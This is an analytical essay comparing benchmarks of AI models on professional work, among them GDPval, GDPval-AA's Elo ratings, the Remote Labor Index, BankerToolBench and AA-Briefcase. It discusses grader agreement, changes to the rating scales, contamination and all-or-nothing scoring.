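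OpenAI takes contamination seriously elsewhere. In December it recommended SWE-Bench Pro over an older coding test, partly because the newer test was meant to be more resistant to contamination. OpenAI did not say in that announcement, or in the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, whether it trained the released models on GDPval tasks or close copies of them. There is no evidence that it did, but an explicit denial would be more convincing than the cutoff date.

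### Does better elicitation count as progress?

Gains from better prompts and tools count as progress for someone deciding whether to use AI for a report this month. A client wants a PDF without black squares, whether the improvement came from a new model or a better prompt. Companies also sell models together with their tools, so people use the combination. The distinction also tends to fade over time. If developers train the next model to check its pages without being told, users will no longer need a long prompt to get that behavior.

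The 5-point gain from prompting mostly does not count as evidence of how fast models are improving, because GPT-5 could already produce the better work when OpenAI released it. A chart that credits the gain to a later model puts it at the wrong date and makes the trend look steeper. Gains of this kind also run out, since an error such as the black squares can be fixed only once. Giving older models the same help before comparing them would make the comparison fairer. OpenAI did this for its four models in September 2025 but apparently not for GPT-5 in December.

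Targeted training is harder to classify, and it matters more to the debate about a stall. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* gives some support to Newport's view that companies were only refining existing models. If the headline is right, OpenAI's score rose 44 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 without a completely new base model, the product of pretraining. GPT-5.5, which had one, added 1.9 points, though there was little room left at the top of the scale. Newport may well have been right about where the gains would come from, but he was wrong to expect them to be small, at least on work like GDPval's.

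## Reruns graded by AI models instead of experts

Grading one model the way OpenAI did in September 2025 takes about 2,000 hours of professional time. An automated grader needs only computing time, which makes it practical to test hundreds of models. By July 2026, OpenAI was quoting ratings from an AI-graded rerun instead of its own scores. These ratings are useful only if automated graders choose roughly the same work as experts, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do.

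### OpenAI's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues trained an experimental grader, based on GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, to compare deliverables as the experts did. In three runs over the gold subset, it agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

On GPT-5's work, graders would agree about 52% of the time by chance. If agreement on that work was average, the experts agreed 19 points more often than chance and the automated grader 14 points more often. The five-point gap is therefore about a quarter of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

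The grader agreed with experts less often on capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier research in which models favoured their own answers. Strong work may simply be harder to judge, since experts also agreed less about it. But the grader matched the experts most closely on other companies' models, including Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. A grader that favours recent OpenAI models more than it favours GPT-4o would make OpenAI's progress look faster than it was.

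The grader also could not reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks. It had no internet access, so it could not grade tasks such as finding music online. It could run only Python, which ruled out three software development tasks. It did poorly with sounds other than speech, and it lacked some fonts, so some of the experts' documents did not display as intended. OpenAI offered the grader as a public service but still recommended human experts, and did not consider it "a full substitute" for them.

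### How GDPval-AA works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, runs GDPval-AA and describes the procedure in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. GDPval-AA uses OpenAI's 220 public tasks, but it compares models with each other, and AI models do all the grading.

In the current version, a model starts each task in a fresh sandbox, an isolated computer that holds the reference files and a large set of preinstalled software. A program called Stirrup runs every model in the same way and gives it six tools, which let it search the web, fetch a page, view an image, run commands, submit its files, or give up and state a reason. The model makes one attempt per task and has up to 250 turns, each a message and any tool calls in it. As in GDPval, it cannot ask questions.

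An automated grader then compares two models' submissions for the same task, labelled A and B at random. It receives the request, the reference files and both submissions, with documents supplied as text and as page images. The grader for each comparison is GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini, which can process those formats directly.

In an example task from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, an audio technician must draw a one-page stage plot for a touring band of five, with icons for the amplifiers, microphones and monitor speakers, and number the monitors counterclockwise from stage right. The grader has to know that stage right is the performers' right, which is on the left of the page when the front of the stage is at the bottom. A grader that gets this backwards could reward a neat plot that would confuse venue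 crews.

The company first pairs each model with a wide range of opponents, then mostly with models of similar strength, because those results are harder to predict and so more informative. It fits Elo ratings to all the verdicts, counting a tie as half a win for each side. In the usual Elo formula, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

On 3 June 2026, in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a rating of 1890 and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, had 1753. The gap is 137 points:

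P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−137/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.454) ≈ 0.69

The grader should therefore prefer the newer model's work about 69% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The ratings have margins of error of about ±35 and ±40 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is between about 84 and 190 points, and the expected win rate is between 62% and 75%.

### Why the versions do not form one line

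GDPval-AA has had three versions since January 2026:

| Version | Started | Graders | Fixed point of the scale | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, later Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apparently GPT-5.1 without reasoning, at 1000 | 100 |
| 2 | June 2026 | Panel of three models | Human experts at 1000 | 250 |
| 2.1 | September 2026 | Panel of three models | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 | 250 |

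An Elo scale has no natural zero, so the company has to fix one rating and measure the others from it. When it changes the fixed point, every rating moves. Opus 4.8 had 1890 points on 3 June and 1638 on 16 June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 2. GPT-5.5 went from 1769 to 1531. Joining the versions into one line would make both models seem to have suddenly become much worse. It would also show no progress at Anthropic from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, which was released four months later and has 1866 points in version 2.1.

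Subtracting about 245 points would fix this for the two models, which lost 252 and 238 points, but might not for weaker models. Version 2 also changed the graders, the software and the turn limit, and weaker models may have gained or lost more from those changes.

Version 2.1 causes a further problem, because it fits the ratings with a model called Crowd-BT, which allows for unreliable graders. In its standard form, the chance that a grader picks A is

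P(grader picks A) = η · P + (1 − η) · (1 − P)

Here P is the chance from the Elo formula, and η is the chance that the grader's verdict is right. Suppose η is 0.82, which is one minus the error rate estimated earlier for OpenAI's experts. If graders pick A 69% of the time, the older formula gives a gap of 137 points, but Crowd-BT gives about 235 because it treats some of A's losses as grading errors. Artificial Analysis notes that the order of the models largely stayed the same. The distances between them changed, so the same monthly gain in points means something different in version 2.1 than in version 2.

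### Progress within version 1

Ratings also changed within version 1, which lasted from January to June 2026, although they should be comparable within a single version. At launch, GPT-5.2 led with 1428 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 1399, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. By 3 June they had 1467 and 1452. In between, Artificial Analysis had replaced the retired Gemini 3 Pro as grader and re-anchored the ratings after fixing rare sandbox failures. The scale seems to have settled by late April, when the company listed Opus 4.7 at the same 1753 points as in June.

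The rise from GPT-5.2's January rating to Opus 4.8's June rating is 462 points, but about 39 of those come from the moving scale. The June leaderboard avoids this problem because it rates old and new models together. For each month in which the top rating rose, starting in February 2025, this table lists the highest-rated model released that month:

| Released | Model | Rating on 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
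| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1048 |
| May 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 1133 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1294 |
| September 2025 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1317 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1452 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 1467 |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1676 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 1769 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 |

The top rating rose by about 42 points a month between February and December 2025, and by about 85 a month over the next five months. It kept rising after GPT-5, though OpenAI's models stopped improving for a while. GPT-5.1, released in November, has 1227 points, 67 fewer than GPT-5.

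Scores also rose at similar rates across developers. From their models of mid-2025 to their best ones of spring 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek all gained between 56 and 67 points a month. OpenAI's own publications could not have shown this, because they include few rival models and almost no older ones.

### Automated graders and experts on the same models

Nine models have both a GDPval win-or-tie rate from OpenAI and a rating on the June leaderboard. The third column converts the win-or-tie rate into a rating, with the human expert at zero:

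| Model | Win-or-tie rate against the expert | As a rating | GDPval-AA rating, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 29.1% | −155 | 1008 |
| o3 | 35.2% | −106 | 753 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | −78 | 1294 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | +125 | 1314 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | +155 | 1467 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 70.9% | +155 | 1482 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | +244 | 1753 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | +276 | 1674 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | +300 | 1769 |

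OpenAI's scores separate 35 pairs of models, and GDPval-AA puts 33 of them in the same order. It reverses only o3 with o4-mini and GPT-5.4 with Opus 4.7. This is good evidence that automated graders can rank models much as experts do, assuming that OpenAI's 2026 scores came from expert graders. The agreement is less impressive because many of the pairs are models released a year apart, which are easy to rank.

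Version 1 of GDPval-AA always used a Google model as the grader, yet the grader rated Gemini 3.1 Pro well below GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. Favouritism towards Google models therefore cannot explain much of the ranking. Later versions use a panel that includes models from three of the ranked companies. Artificial Analysis tested a similar panel for favouritism on a separate legal benchmark and found little, but it reports no such test for GDPval-AA.

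The two measures differ more on the size of the gains. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's score rose by 1.9 percentage points, which is within the margin of error, while the GDPval-AA rating rose by 95 points, with a margin of about ±45. A likely reason is that OpenAI's test left little room for higher scores, while a direct comparison between two models has no maximum score. If so, the apparent slowdown in spring 2026 was partly an artifact of the test.

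### The human anchor

Version 2 set human experts at 1000, which was meant to show how models compare with people. GPT-5.5's rating of 1531 implies that it beats the expert's work about 95% of the time. OpenAI reported that it won or tied 85% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of at most 300 points rather than 531.

Automated graders may rate AI-written work higher than professionals do. The difference could also come from the rating method. If the company mostly compared the experts' deliverables with those of models rated near 1000, the rating gap between the experts and GPT-5.5 depends on a long chain of comparisons between models, and small errors along the chain add up. The different tools may have contributed too.

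Artificial Analysis did not explain in its June announcement how it had placed the experts on the scale. *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that on the day of the release, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI at work, criticised both this omission and the reliance on AI graders. Three months later, version 2.1 dropped the human anchor, so its ratings only compare models with each other.

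### Equal tools

GDPval-AA is most useful for estimating how much of the jump from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 came from new tools, which OpenAI left open. On the June leaderboard, both models used the same tools, and GPT-5.2 was still 173 points ahead, an expected win rate of 73%. The gap in OpenAI's figures is 233 points. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but most of the jump seems to have come from the model itself.

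The leaderboard also includes some consumer apps, and each of them did worse than the same model running in Stirrup:

- Gemini 3 Pro had 972 points in Google's app and 1184 in Stirrup.
- Claude Opus 4.5 had 1319 in Anthropic's app and 1452 in Stirrup.
- Grok 4 had 882 in xAI's app and 989 in Stirrup.
- GPT-5.1 had 1149 in ChatGPT and 1227 in Stirrup.

OpenAI ran Claude Opus 4.1 through Anthropic's consumer app in September 2025. If the app hurt its performance as much then, the expert graders' score understated how good Opus 4.1 was, and its lead over GPT-5 may have been larger than it seemed.

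But the same tools do not suit every model equally well. o3 has 753 points, fewer than the 776 of the main model in the older and smaller GPT-4.1 family. GPT-5 is 541 points ahead of o3, so it should win about 96% of their comparisons, but experts rated the two almost equal. The gap is probably this large because o3 handled Stirrup's long sequences of commands poorly, while newer models have been trained for them. The ratings therefore probably overstate how much the quality of models' office work improved during 2025.

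Some of the ratings are odd. GPT-5 has 1149 points at low reasoning effort and 1000 at medium effort, although experts preferred its work when it reasoned more. The gap is much too large to be sampling error, so something other than the quality of the work, perhaps failed runs, must have lowered one of the two ratings.

### What a rerun cannot check

GDPval-AA is a useful check on how OpenAI ran the test, because an outside company with no model of its own to sell runs it. But it uses the same 220 tasks, so if they are unrepresentative, or developers have trained on them, GDPval-AA has the same problem. The even progress across developers does not rule out training on the tasks, because every developer can download them.

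In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of its overall index that rests on private test material, to 40%, to make it harder for laboratories to game the results. In October it removed GDPval-AA, once the most heavily weighted test in the index, and kept it as a separate leaderboard. The new index gives more weight to tests such as AA-Briefcase, which has private tasks.

There is also too little evidence on how well the AI graders match experts. Artificial Analysis chose its automated checker for Humanity's Last Exam by comparing it with human judgment, but reports no comparison with experts for GDPval-AA. OpenAI did compare its grader with experts, using an older grader that judged models' work against people's. The newer graders are probably better, but they often have to choose between two strong models' work, which is harder than telling a weak model's report from an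 expert's.

It would help a lot if experts graded 300 of the pairs that the automated graders have already judged. At a little over an hour per pair, this would take less than a fifth of the time that OpenAI spent on a single model, and it would measure agreement between the experts and the automated graders to within about 5 percentage points. The experts could also say whether they would accept either deliverable. An Elo rating doesn't measure this, because one deliverable can win even when both are unusable.

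## Tests that ask whether the work could be accepted as delivered

From October 2025, several groups published tests in which graders decide whether a deliverable is good enough to use. The best models scored very low on most of these tests, even as GDPval scores climbed past 70% and then 80%.

### Beating a colleague and meeting a standard

If M is the quality of the model's deliverable and H the quality of the expert's, GDPval's win-or-tie rate estimates

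P(M ≥ H)

A test with a fixed standard estimates

P(M ≥ c)

where c is the quality at which a client or manager would accept the work.

The share of a model's deliverables that are usable can be much higher or lower than the share that match or beat an expert's. On GDPval, perhaps 82% of GPT-5's deliverables were usable, while 39% won or tied. Under a strict standard the usable share is the lower one, because a model can beat most experts' everyday work and still fall short of what a bank would send to a client.

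A fixed standard is useful for measuring progress over years because c does not depend on who else attempted the task. A win-or-tie rate does, and Zeinali and colleagues saw one fall by about half when the human experts had help from Claude. But c is often a grader's unwritten judgment, which can become stricter as people get used to good AI work. The bar also varies between tests, so passing one test 70% of the time may take less skill than passing another 15% of the time.

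### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) took its tasks from the market for freelance work. It is a joint project of the non-profit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. The researchers hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 per sample. They collected 550 projects, mostly this way, and kept 240. Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable.

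The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours per project, and the median price was $200. Together, the projects are worth about $144,000.

Three trained evaluators judge each AI deliverable by majority vote. They read the brief, look at the freelancer's version, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics first but dropped them because a design can meet every listed criterion and still look amateurish. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

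This standard depends partly on the freelancer's work. To pass, a deliverable must satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's version does and also be acceptable to a client. The evaluators' three-point scale has no clear place for work that a client would accept but that is plainly weaker than the freelancer's. Nearly half of GPT-5's losing deliverables on GDPval fit that description. The automation rate is therefore similar to a win-or-tie rate that also requires client acceptance, and it probably understates how much of the work a client could use.

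This hardly mattered at launch, because most of the work fell far short of both standards. Manus, an agent built by the company Butterfly Effect, did best, completing six of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 completed four and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of the set, so they were cheaper than average. About 46% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupt files. One agent made an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

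Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, against 70.8% for GDPval's graders. Most of that difference comes from the low pass rate, since two evaluators who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree 94% of the time. The evaluators also averaged 11 minutes per judgment, while GDPval's graders took more than an hour, presumably because a deliverable such as an eight-second video can be rejected quickly. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves.

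They also had evaluators compare pairs of AI deliverables and computed Elo ratings, with the human freelancers fixed at 1,000. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, so evaluators would be expected to prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time. The comparisons could therefore distinguish between agents even though nearly all the work failed. Newer models generally rated higher than older ones. The automation rate could not have established this, because each model had only two to six passes.

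### From six projects to about 38

The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the first large update to July 2026. The table lists the automation rates of successive OpenAI and Anthropic models on the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the number of projects each rate implies.

| Model | Release | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.67% | 4 |
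| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 2.08% to 2.50% | 5 to 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 2.08% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.80% | about 38 |

Mazeika and colleagues say they score models only on the 230 projects they keep private, but the ten public ones seem to be counted too, because the older rates correspond to whole numbers of projects only if the total is 240. If so, developers could have trained their models on a small part of the test.

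The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to Fable 5. The model passed 35 of those (16.1%), so its pass rate over all 240 must be at least 14.6%. Its leaderboard score of 15.8% would fit 38 passes out of 240.

Scale Labs gives no margins of error, and they are wide for the early models. Four passes out of 240 could reflect a true rate of anywhere from about 0.5% to 4%, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5. The difference between GPT-5.5's 15 passes and Opus 4.8's 20 could also be due to chance. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, at 7.5 points with a margin of about ±6. The rise since launch is much larger than the margins of error.

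OpenAI's models allow a comparison with GDPval. Converting both sets of scores to rating points, with the human at zero, puts them on the same scale:

| Step | Gain on GDPval | Gain on RLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 233 | at most 72 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 145 | at least 166 |

The largest rise in GDPval scores came between August and December 2025, but the rise on RLI over the same period amounted to only one or two extra projects. This supports the suspicion that GPT-5.2 had mainly learned to make good office files, since a model that had become much better at all kinds of professional work should have passed more than a couple of additional projects, such as animations and floor plans. In the following months, scores rose by similar amounts on both tests.

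### What changed besides the models

Part of the spring's gain came from changes in how the testers ran the models. At launch, Mazeika and colleagues used either OpenHands, an open-source agent program, or a Scale AI program that lets a model operate a desktop. Scale Labs gives the spending limit as $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the much more generous setup in use by July. Each model worked in its own company's coding agent for up to 24 hours, on a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs such as Blender and GIMP, and with a graphics processor where needed. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

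The testers also added a second agent that inspects each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that agents are too optimistic about their own work and that the second agent improves results, but does not say by how much. GPT-5 still has its launch score on the leaderboard, so the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 reflects both better models and better elicitation, as OpenAI's December figures for GDPval did.

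Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are easier to compare because they come from one company, ran in the same software and appeared within weeks of each other. The rate nearly doubled from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. But Fable 5 is also more expensive, so some of the increase reflects higher spending per project rather than technical progress over those weeks.

The Decoder points out that progress on RLI does not closely follow release dates. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, completed three projects, fewer than GPT-5 had. With counts this small, we can learn little from one company's weak result, but it is a reason to follow several model families and not only the leader.

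### The AI judge that overstated progress

The testers tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, and the result bears directly on reruns such as GDPval-AA. The judge opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The testers set its threshold so that it accepted about as many deliverables from four earlier models as the humans had, 3.3%. They then gave it work from two models that had not been used to set the threshold.

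| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The pass rate roughly doubled from the earlier models to the newer ones when humans graded the work, but rose about sixfold when the judge did. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

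According to the Center for AI Safety, checking this work takes the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge that looks at the picture without opening the 3D model will overrate the work. If newer AI models get better at producing work that looks good at a glance, an AI judge will overstate their progress.

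GDPval-AA does not test whether work is acceptable, so the error may not be the same size there. But there too, the ranking of the models is more reliable than the gaps between their scores.

### Junior bankers' work

RLI contains little of the spreadsheet work and report writing at which models do best on GDPval. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests that kind of work in a single profession. Its 100 tasks are routine work for junior investment bankers, such as valuing a company, modelling a debt-financed takeover or preparing a pitch for a client. Handshake AI, the company behind the test, worked with 502 current and former bankers. Most answered surveys about what junior bankers do, and 172 wrote, reviewed and graded the tasks. The tasks took a banker 5 hours on average and 21 at most.

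The model receives a request much like one from a senior banker, a folder of documents, and access to market data and company filings as they stood on a past date. It often has to return several files that agree with one another. Bankers wrote a rubric of about 150 criteria for each task, with weights from 1 for a nicety to 10 for something critical. The score is

score = 100 · Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and pᵢ is 1 if the deliverable meets it and 0 if not. An AI grader that can open the files and inspect their formulas applies the rubric. It agreed with bankers' verdicts 88.2% of the time, and bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time.

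A weighted average of 150 checks is hard to interpret, so Lau and colleagues also looked for the rubric score that best separates work bankers would accept from work they wouldn't. Bankers rated AI deliverables from 1 (unusable) to 5 (sendable as it is). None received a 5. Lau and colleagues counted ratings of 4, for work needing light edits, as acceptable, and applied the resulting cut-off to all nine models tested. By this measure, the best model, GPT-5.4, produced acceptable work on 16% of tasks, and nearly half of the models managed 4% or less.

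An even stricter measure is the share of deliverables that meet every critical criterion. That share was 2% for GPT-5.4, 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 1% for each of the other models.

GPT-5.4 also passed mostly the same tasks each time. It passed all three of its attempts on 13% of tasks, against an average of 16% for a single attempt. If its successes had been random, it would have passed all three on fewer than 1% of tasks. A bank could therefore, in principle, learn which jobs to give it.

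In OpenAI's own figures, the same model won or tied 83% of its GDPval comparisons and scored 87.3% on an internal test of investment banking spreadsheets. Some of Lau and colleagues' examples help explain why these scores are so far above 16%. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the most polished files of any model, and its financial models looked promising. But it had typed in most of the key values as plain numbers where a banker would use formulas, so nothing else updates when a senior banker changes an assumption. A reader who only checks whether the numbers look right could miss this. GPT-5.4 also made substantive errors, such as adding $75 million of cost savings to revenue in one merger model.

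Some criteria concern house style. One deck failed a check because it used Netflix red instead of the bank's blue. Such failures are easy to fix, and they lower the average score more than the usefulness of the work.

When Lau and colleagues expanded the prompts with layout guidance and the conventions that experienced bankers take for granted, scores rose significantly. They conclude that models may already be somewhat useful to bankers who are willing to write much more detailed requests than they would send a colleague. One could say either that the models didn't know the conventions or that the original request left them out. OpenAI ran the reverse experiment on GDPval by shortening the prompts.

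Progress between model generations was uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained little on Opus 4.5, since both typed in their numbers. A model can also beat its predecessor on most tasks while getting only slightly closer to acceptable work. GPT-5.4 outscored GPT-5.2 on 70 of the 100 tasks, close to the 77% that their GDPval-AA ratings predict. But the average score can have risen only a few points from GPT-5.2's 56% or so, because even the best model failed nearly half of the criteria.

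### Four projects, 25,000 messages

*Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a less tidy test from Artificial Analysis, the company behind GDPval-AA. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks in four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks. The tasks were written by people who had worked at firms such as Google and McKinsey. For every task, the model has to find what it needs among hundreds of files, including contradictory emails and long Slack threads. The four projects contain more than 25,000 Slack messages in total. All the scored tasks are private.

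AI graders apply a rubric to each deliverable and compare pairs of models' work on analysis and presentation. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric pass rate at the launch in June 2026, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, or about three. On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half the checks. A human consultant would presumably also miss some requirement buried in a Slack thread, so 100% is the wrong comparison, but nobody knows the right one.

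Weaker models miss relevant files or hand in nothing usable, while stronger ones deliver finished work but omit requirements, including some that appear only in the source files. Artificial Analysis also worked out how many files a model must read to pass each check. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that depended only on the prompt and about 40% of those that required reading five or more files.

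The models that produced the best-looking deliverables checked images of their own work. Fable 5 did this 21 times per task on average, and Opus 4.8 did it 12 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro did it about once every ten tasks and often submitted files it had never looked at. GPT-5 had behaved much the same way on GDPval until Patwardhan and colleagues told it to inspect every page.

### A lower bar

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from a group at MIT FutureTech, sets a modest standard compared with the demanding tests above. It covers more than 6,000 O*NET tasks that a language model could attempt in text, and uses over 60,000 ratings of the results from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% for models of the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

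The title refers to two ways automation might arrive. AI could suddenly master a narrow set of tasks (a crashing wave) or improve gradually on nearly all tasks (a rising tide). Mertens and colleagues found mostly gradual, broad improvement.

The level Mertens and colleagues report is far above GPT-4o's 12.5% on GDPval, although GPT-4o came out in the same quarter as their study's starting point. Different standards explain much of the gap, since a worker can find a text good enough while a GDPval grader prefers the expert's version. The choice of tasks also explains much of it, since Mertens and colleagues began with work that language models can attempt.

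Progress was also slower in the study than on GDPval. The rise from 60% to 70% equals about 77 rating points in 15 months, or 5 a month, while OpenAI's models gained about 18 a month on GDPval over nearly the same period. The comparison is loose, because the GDPval figures cover only OpenAI's models while the study's cover others too, and because "above 70%" means the study's gain could be a few points larger. Still, it suggests that GDPval scores rose faster partly because of the kind of deliverable it uses. Models were already fairly good at plain text in 2024 and had more room to improve on slides and spreadsheets.

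The study covers the months when people were debating whether AI progress had stalled, and its results contradict the claim that workers could not see any improvement. Measurements at two dates can't show whether improvement was slowing by the end. Mertens and colleagues forecast that models will complete most text tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. A steady gain of 5 rating points a month would give 91% to 94% during 2030, so the forecast doesn't require progress to accelerate, though the trend would have to last for over four more years.

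### How one model can score 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 won or tied 85% of its GDPval comparisons and passed 6% of RLI projects. Both figures are roughly the share of tasks on which graders found its work at least as good as a professional's, so the scoring rule can explain little of this gap. Most of it must come from differences between the tasks.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference between the two tests to the content and context of their tasks. For RLI, content seems to matter more. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval covers work common to many professions, such as writing and administration, and they designed RLI to include the animation, 3D modelling and audio production that make up much of the freelance market. A language model that can write a good care plan has had little training in modelling a ring's prongs. On one RLI task, an engagement ring with a new stone, the best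 model did much better than earlier models but still produced crude, rounded prongs.

Missing context can't explain RLI's low scores, because the freelancers supplied everything needed to do the job. It does matter for the office tests. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* had already observed that models seemed weaker in occupations where people must read between the lines of what a client wants, and GDPval mostly doesn't test that. In AA-Briefcase, strong models scored about 15 points lower when they had to search through files. But they also failed nearly half of the checks that needed no files, so missing context explains only part of their failures.

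Task length explains these results less well than it seems to. BankerToolBench's tasks take 5 hours on average, no longer than GDPval's. The Center for AI Safety found that pass rates on RLI stayed flat or rose slightly as tasks took people longer, whereas on GDPval they fell. Current models can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing a piece of music, but they can finish in a few minutes some illustrations that take a person hours. The RLI finding rests on few successes, only 15 for GPT-5.5, but it is evidence against applying METR's time horizon to this kind of work.

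All-or-nothing scoring does much more. Suppose a deliverable has to pass n checks, and the model passes each one independently with probability p. The chance that it passes them all is

P(all) = pⁿ

If a task has 20 checks and a model passes each one 90% of the time, it delivers flawless work about 12% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. The true figure would be higher because real errors cluster, since a model that misunderstands the request fails several checks at once. Still, the calculation shows how a model can get most details right but rarely deliver acceptable work. A grader who compares the model's file with an expert's weighs the faults in both.

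This kind of scoring also distorts the shape of progress. Suppose a model's error rate on each of the 20 checks halves with every generation:

| Errors per check | Flawless deliverables |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.004% |
| 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 60% |

Steady improvement barely changes the score for two generations, and then the score rises quickly. RLI's rise from 2.5% to 15.8% could be an example. If so, the launch score didn't reflect progress that agents had already made, and the sixfold rise since then overstates the recent pace of improvement.

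The way tasks and rubrics are chosen also affects scores. BankerToolBench has a milder version of the filter that kept the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam low. Lau and colleagues ran an AI agent on each task before the rubric was final, and the task's author wrote criteria after comparing the agent's work with their own. Rubrics written this way will be especially good at catching the mistakes of that generation of models. RLI's stated reasons for dropping projects concern whether they can be tested, such as the need to talk to a client or a file format that evaluators can't open, so its selection looks neutral with respect to models' success. Test makers also don't control which tests get attention, and a new test on which models already score 90% attracts little.

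### A low level and a slow pace

In the first year after GPT-5, there was nearly always a recent test on which the best model failed the large majority of tasks. The best score was 2.5% on RLI in October 2025, 16% for acceptable work on BankerToolBench in April 2026 and 3% for flawless work on AA-Briefcase in June. Windfall Trust called the RLI result "a sharp reality check". These scores come from different tests, so together they don't show whether AI got better or worse over the period. Fable 5, the model that scored 3% on AA-Briefcase, scored 15.8% on RLI, and the two results were published within about a month of each other.

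The first score on a new test depends on which tasks its makers chose and the standard they set. It can't show how fast AI is improving, because that requires scores from at least two dates. RLI's launch score in October 2025 was equally consistent with a field that had stopped improving and with one about to improve sixfold in nine months. It did show clearly that agents could not replace freelancers at that time.

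If the best agent completes 2.5% of projects, the gain over older agents is at most 2.5 percentage points, but the table above shows that the percentage is a poor guide to progress near zero. A better way to measure progress is to run older models on the new test as well. Lau and colleagues did this, and could report on the day of publication that Google's models had improved a lot on bankers' work and Anthropic's hardly at all.

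A change in scores is informative only if the test stays the same. RLI's testers kept the projects and the human evaluators but changed the agent software and the budget. Lau and colleagues used the same software for all nine models and found that swapping it for two alternatives changed scores by no more than about 2 points, so the choice of software matters little on their kind of task. RLI's larger changes, such as adding the critic and the professional programs, could matter more. Running GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in the July setup would show how much.

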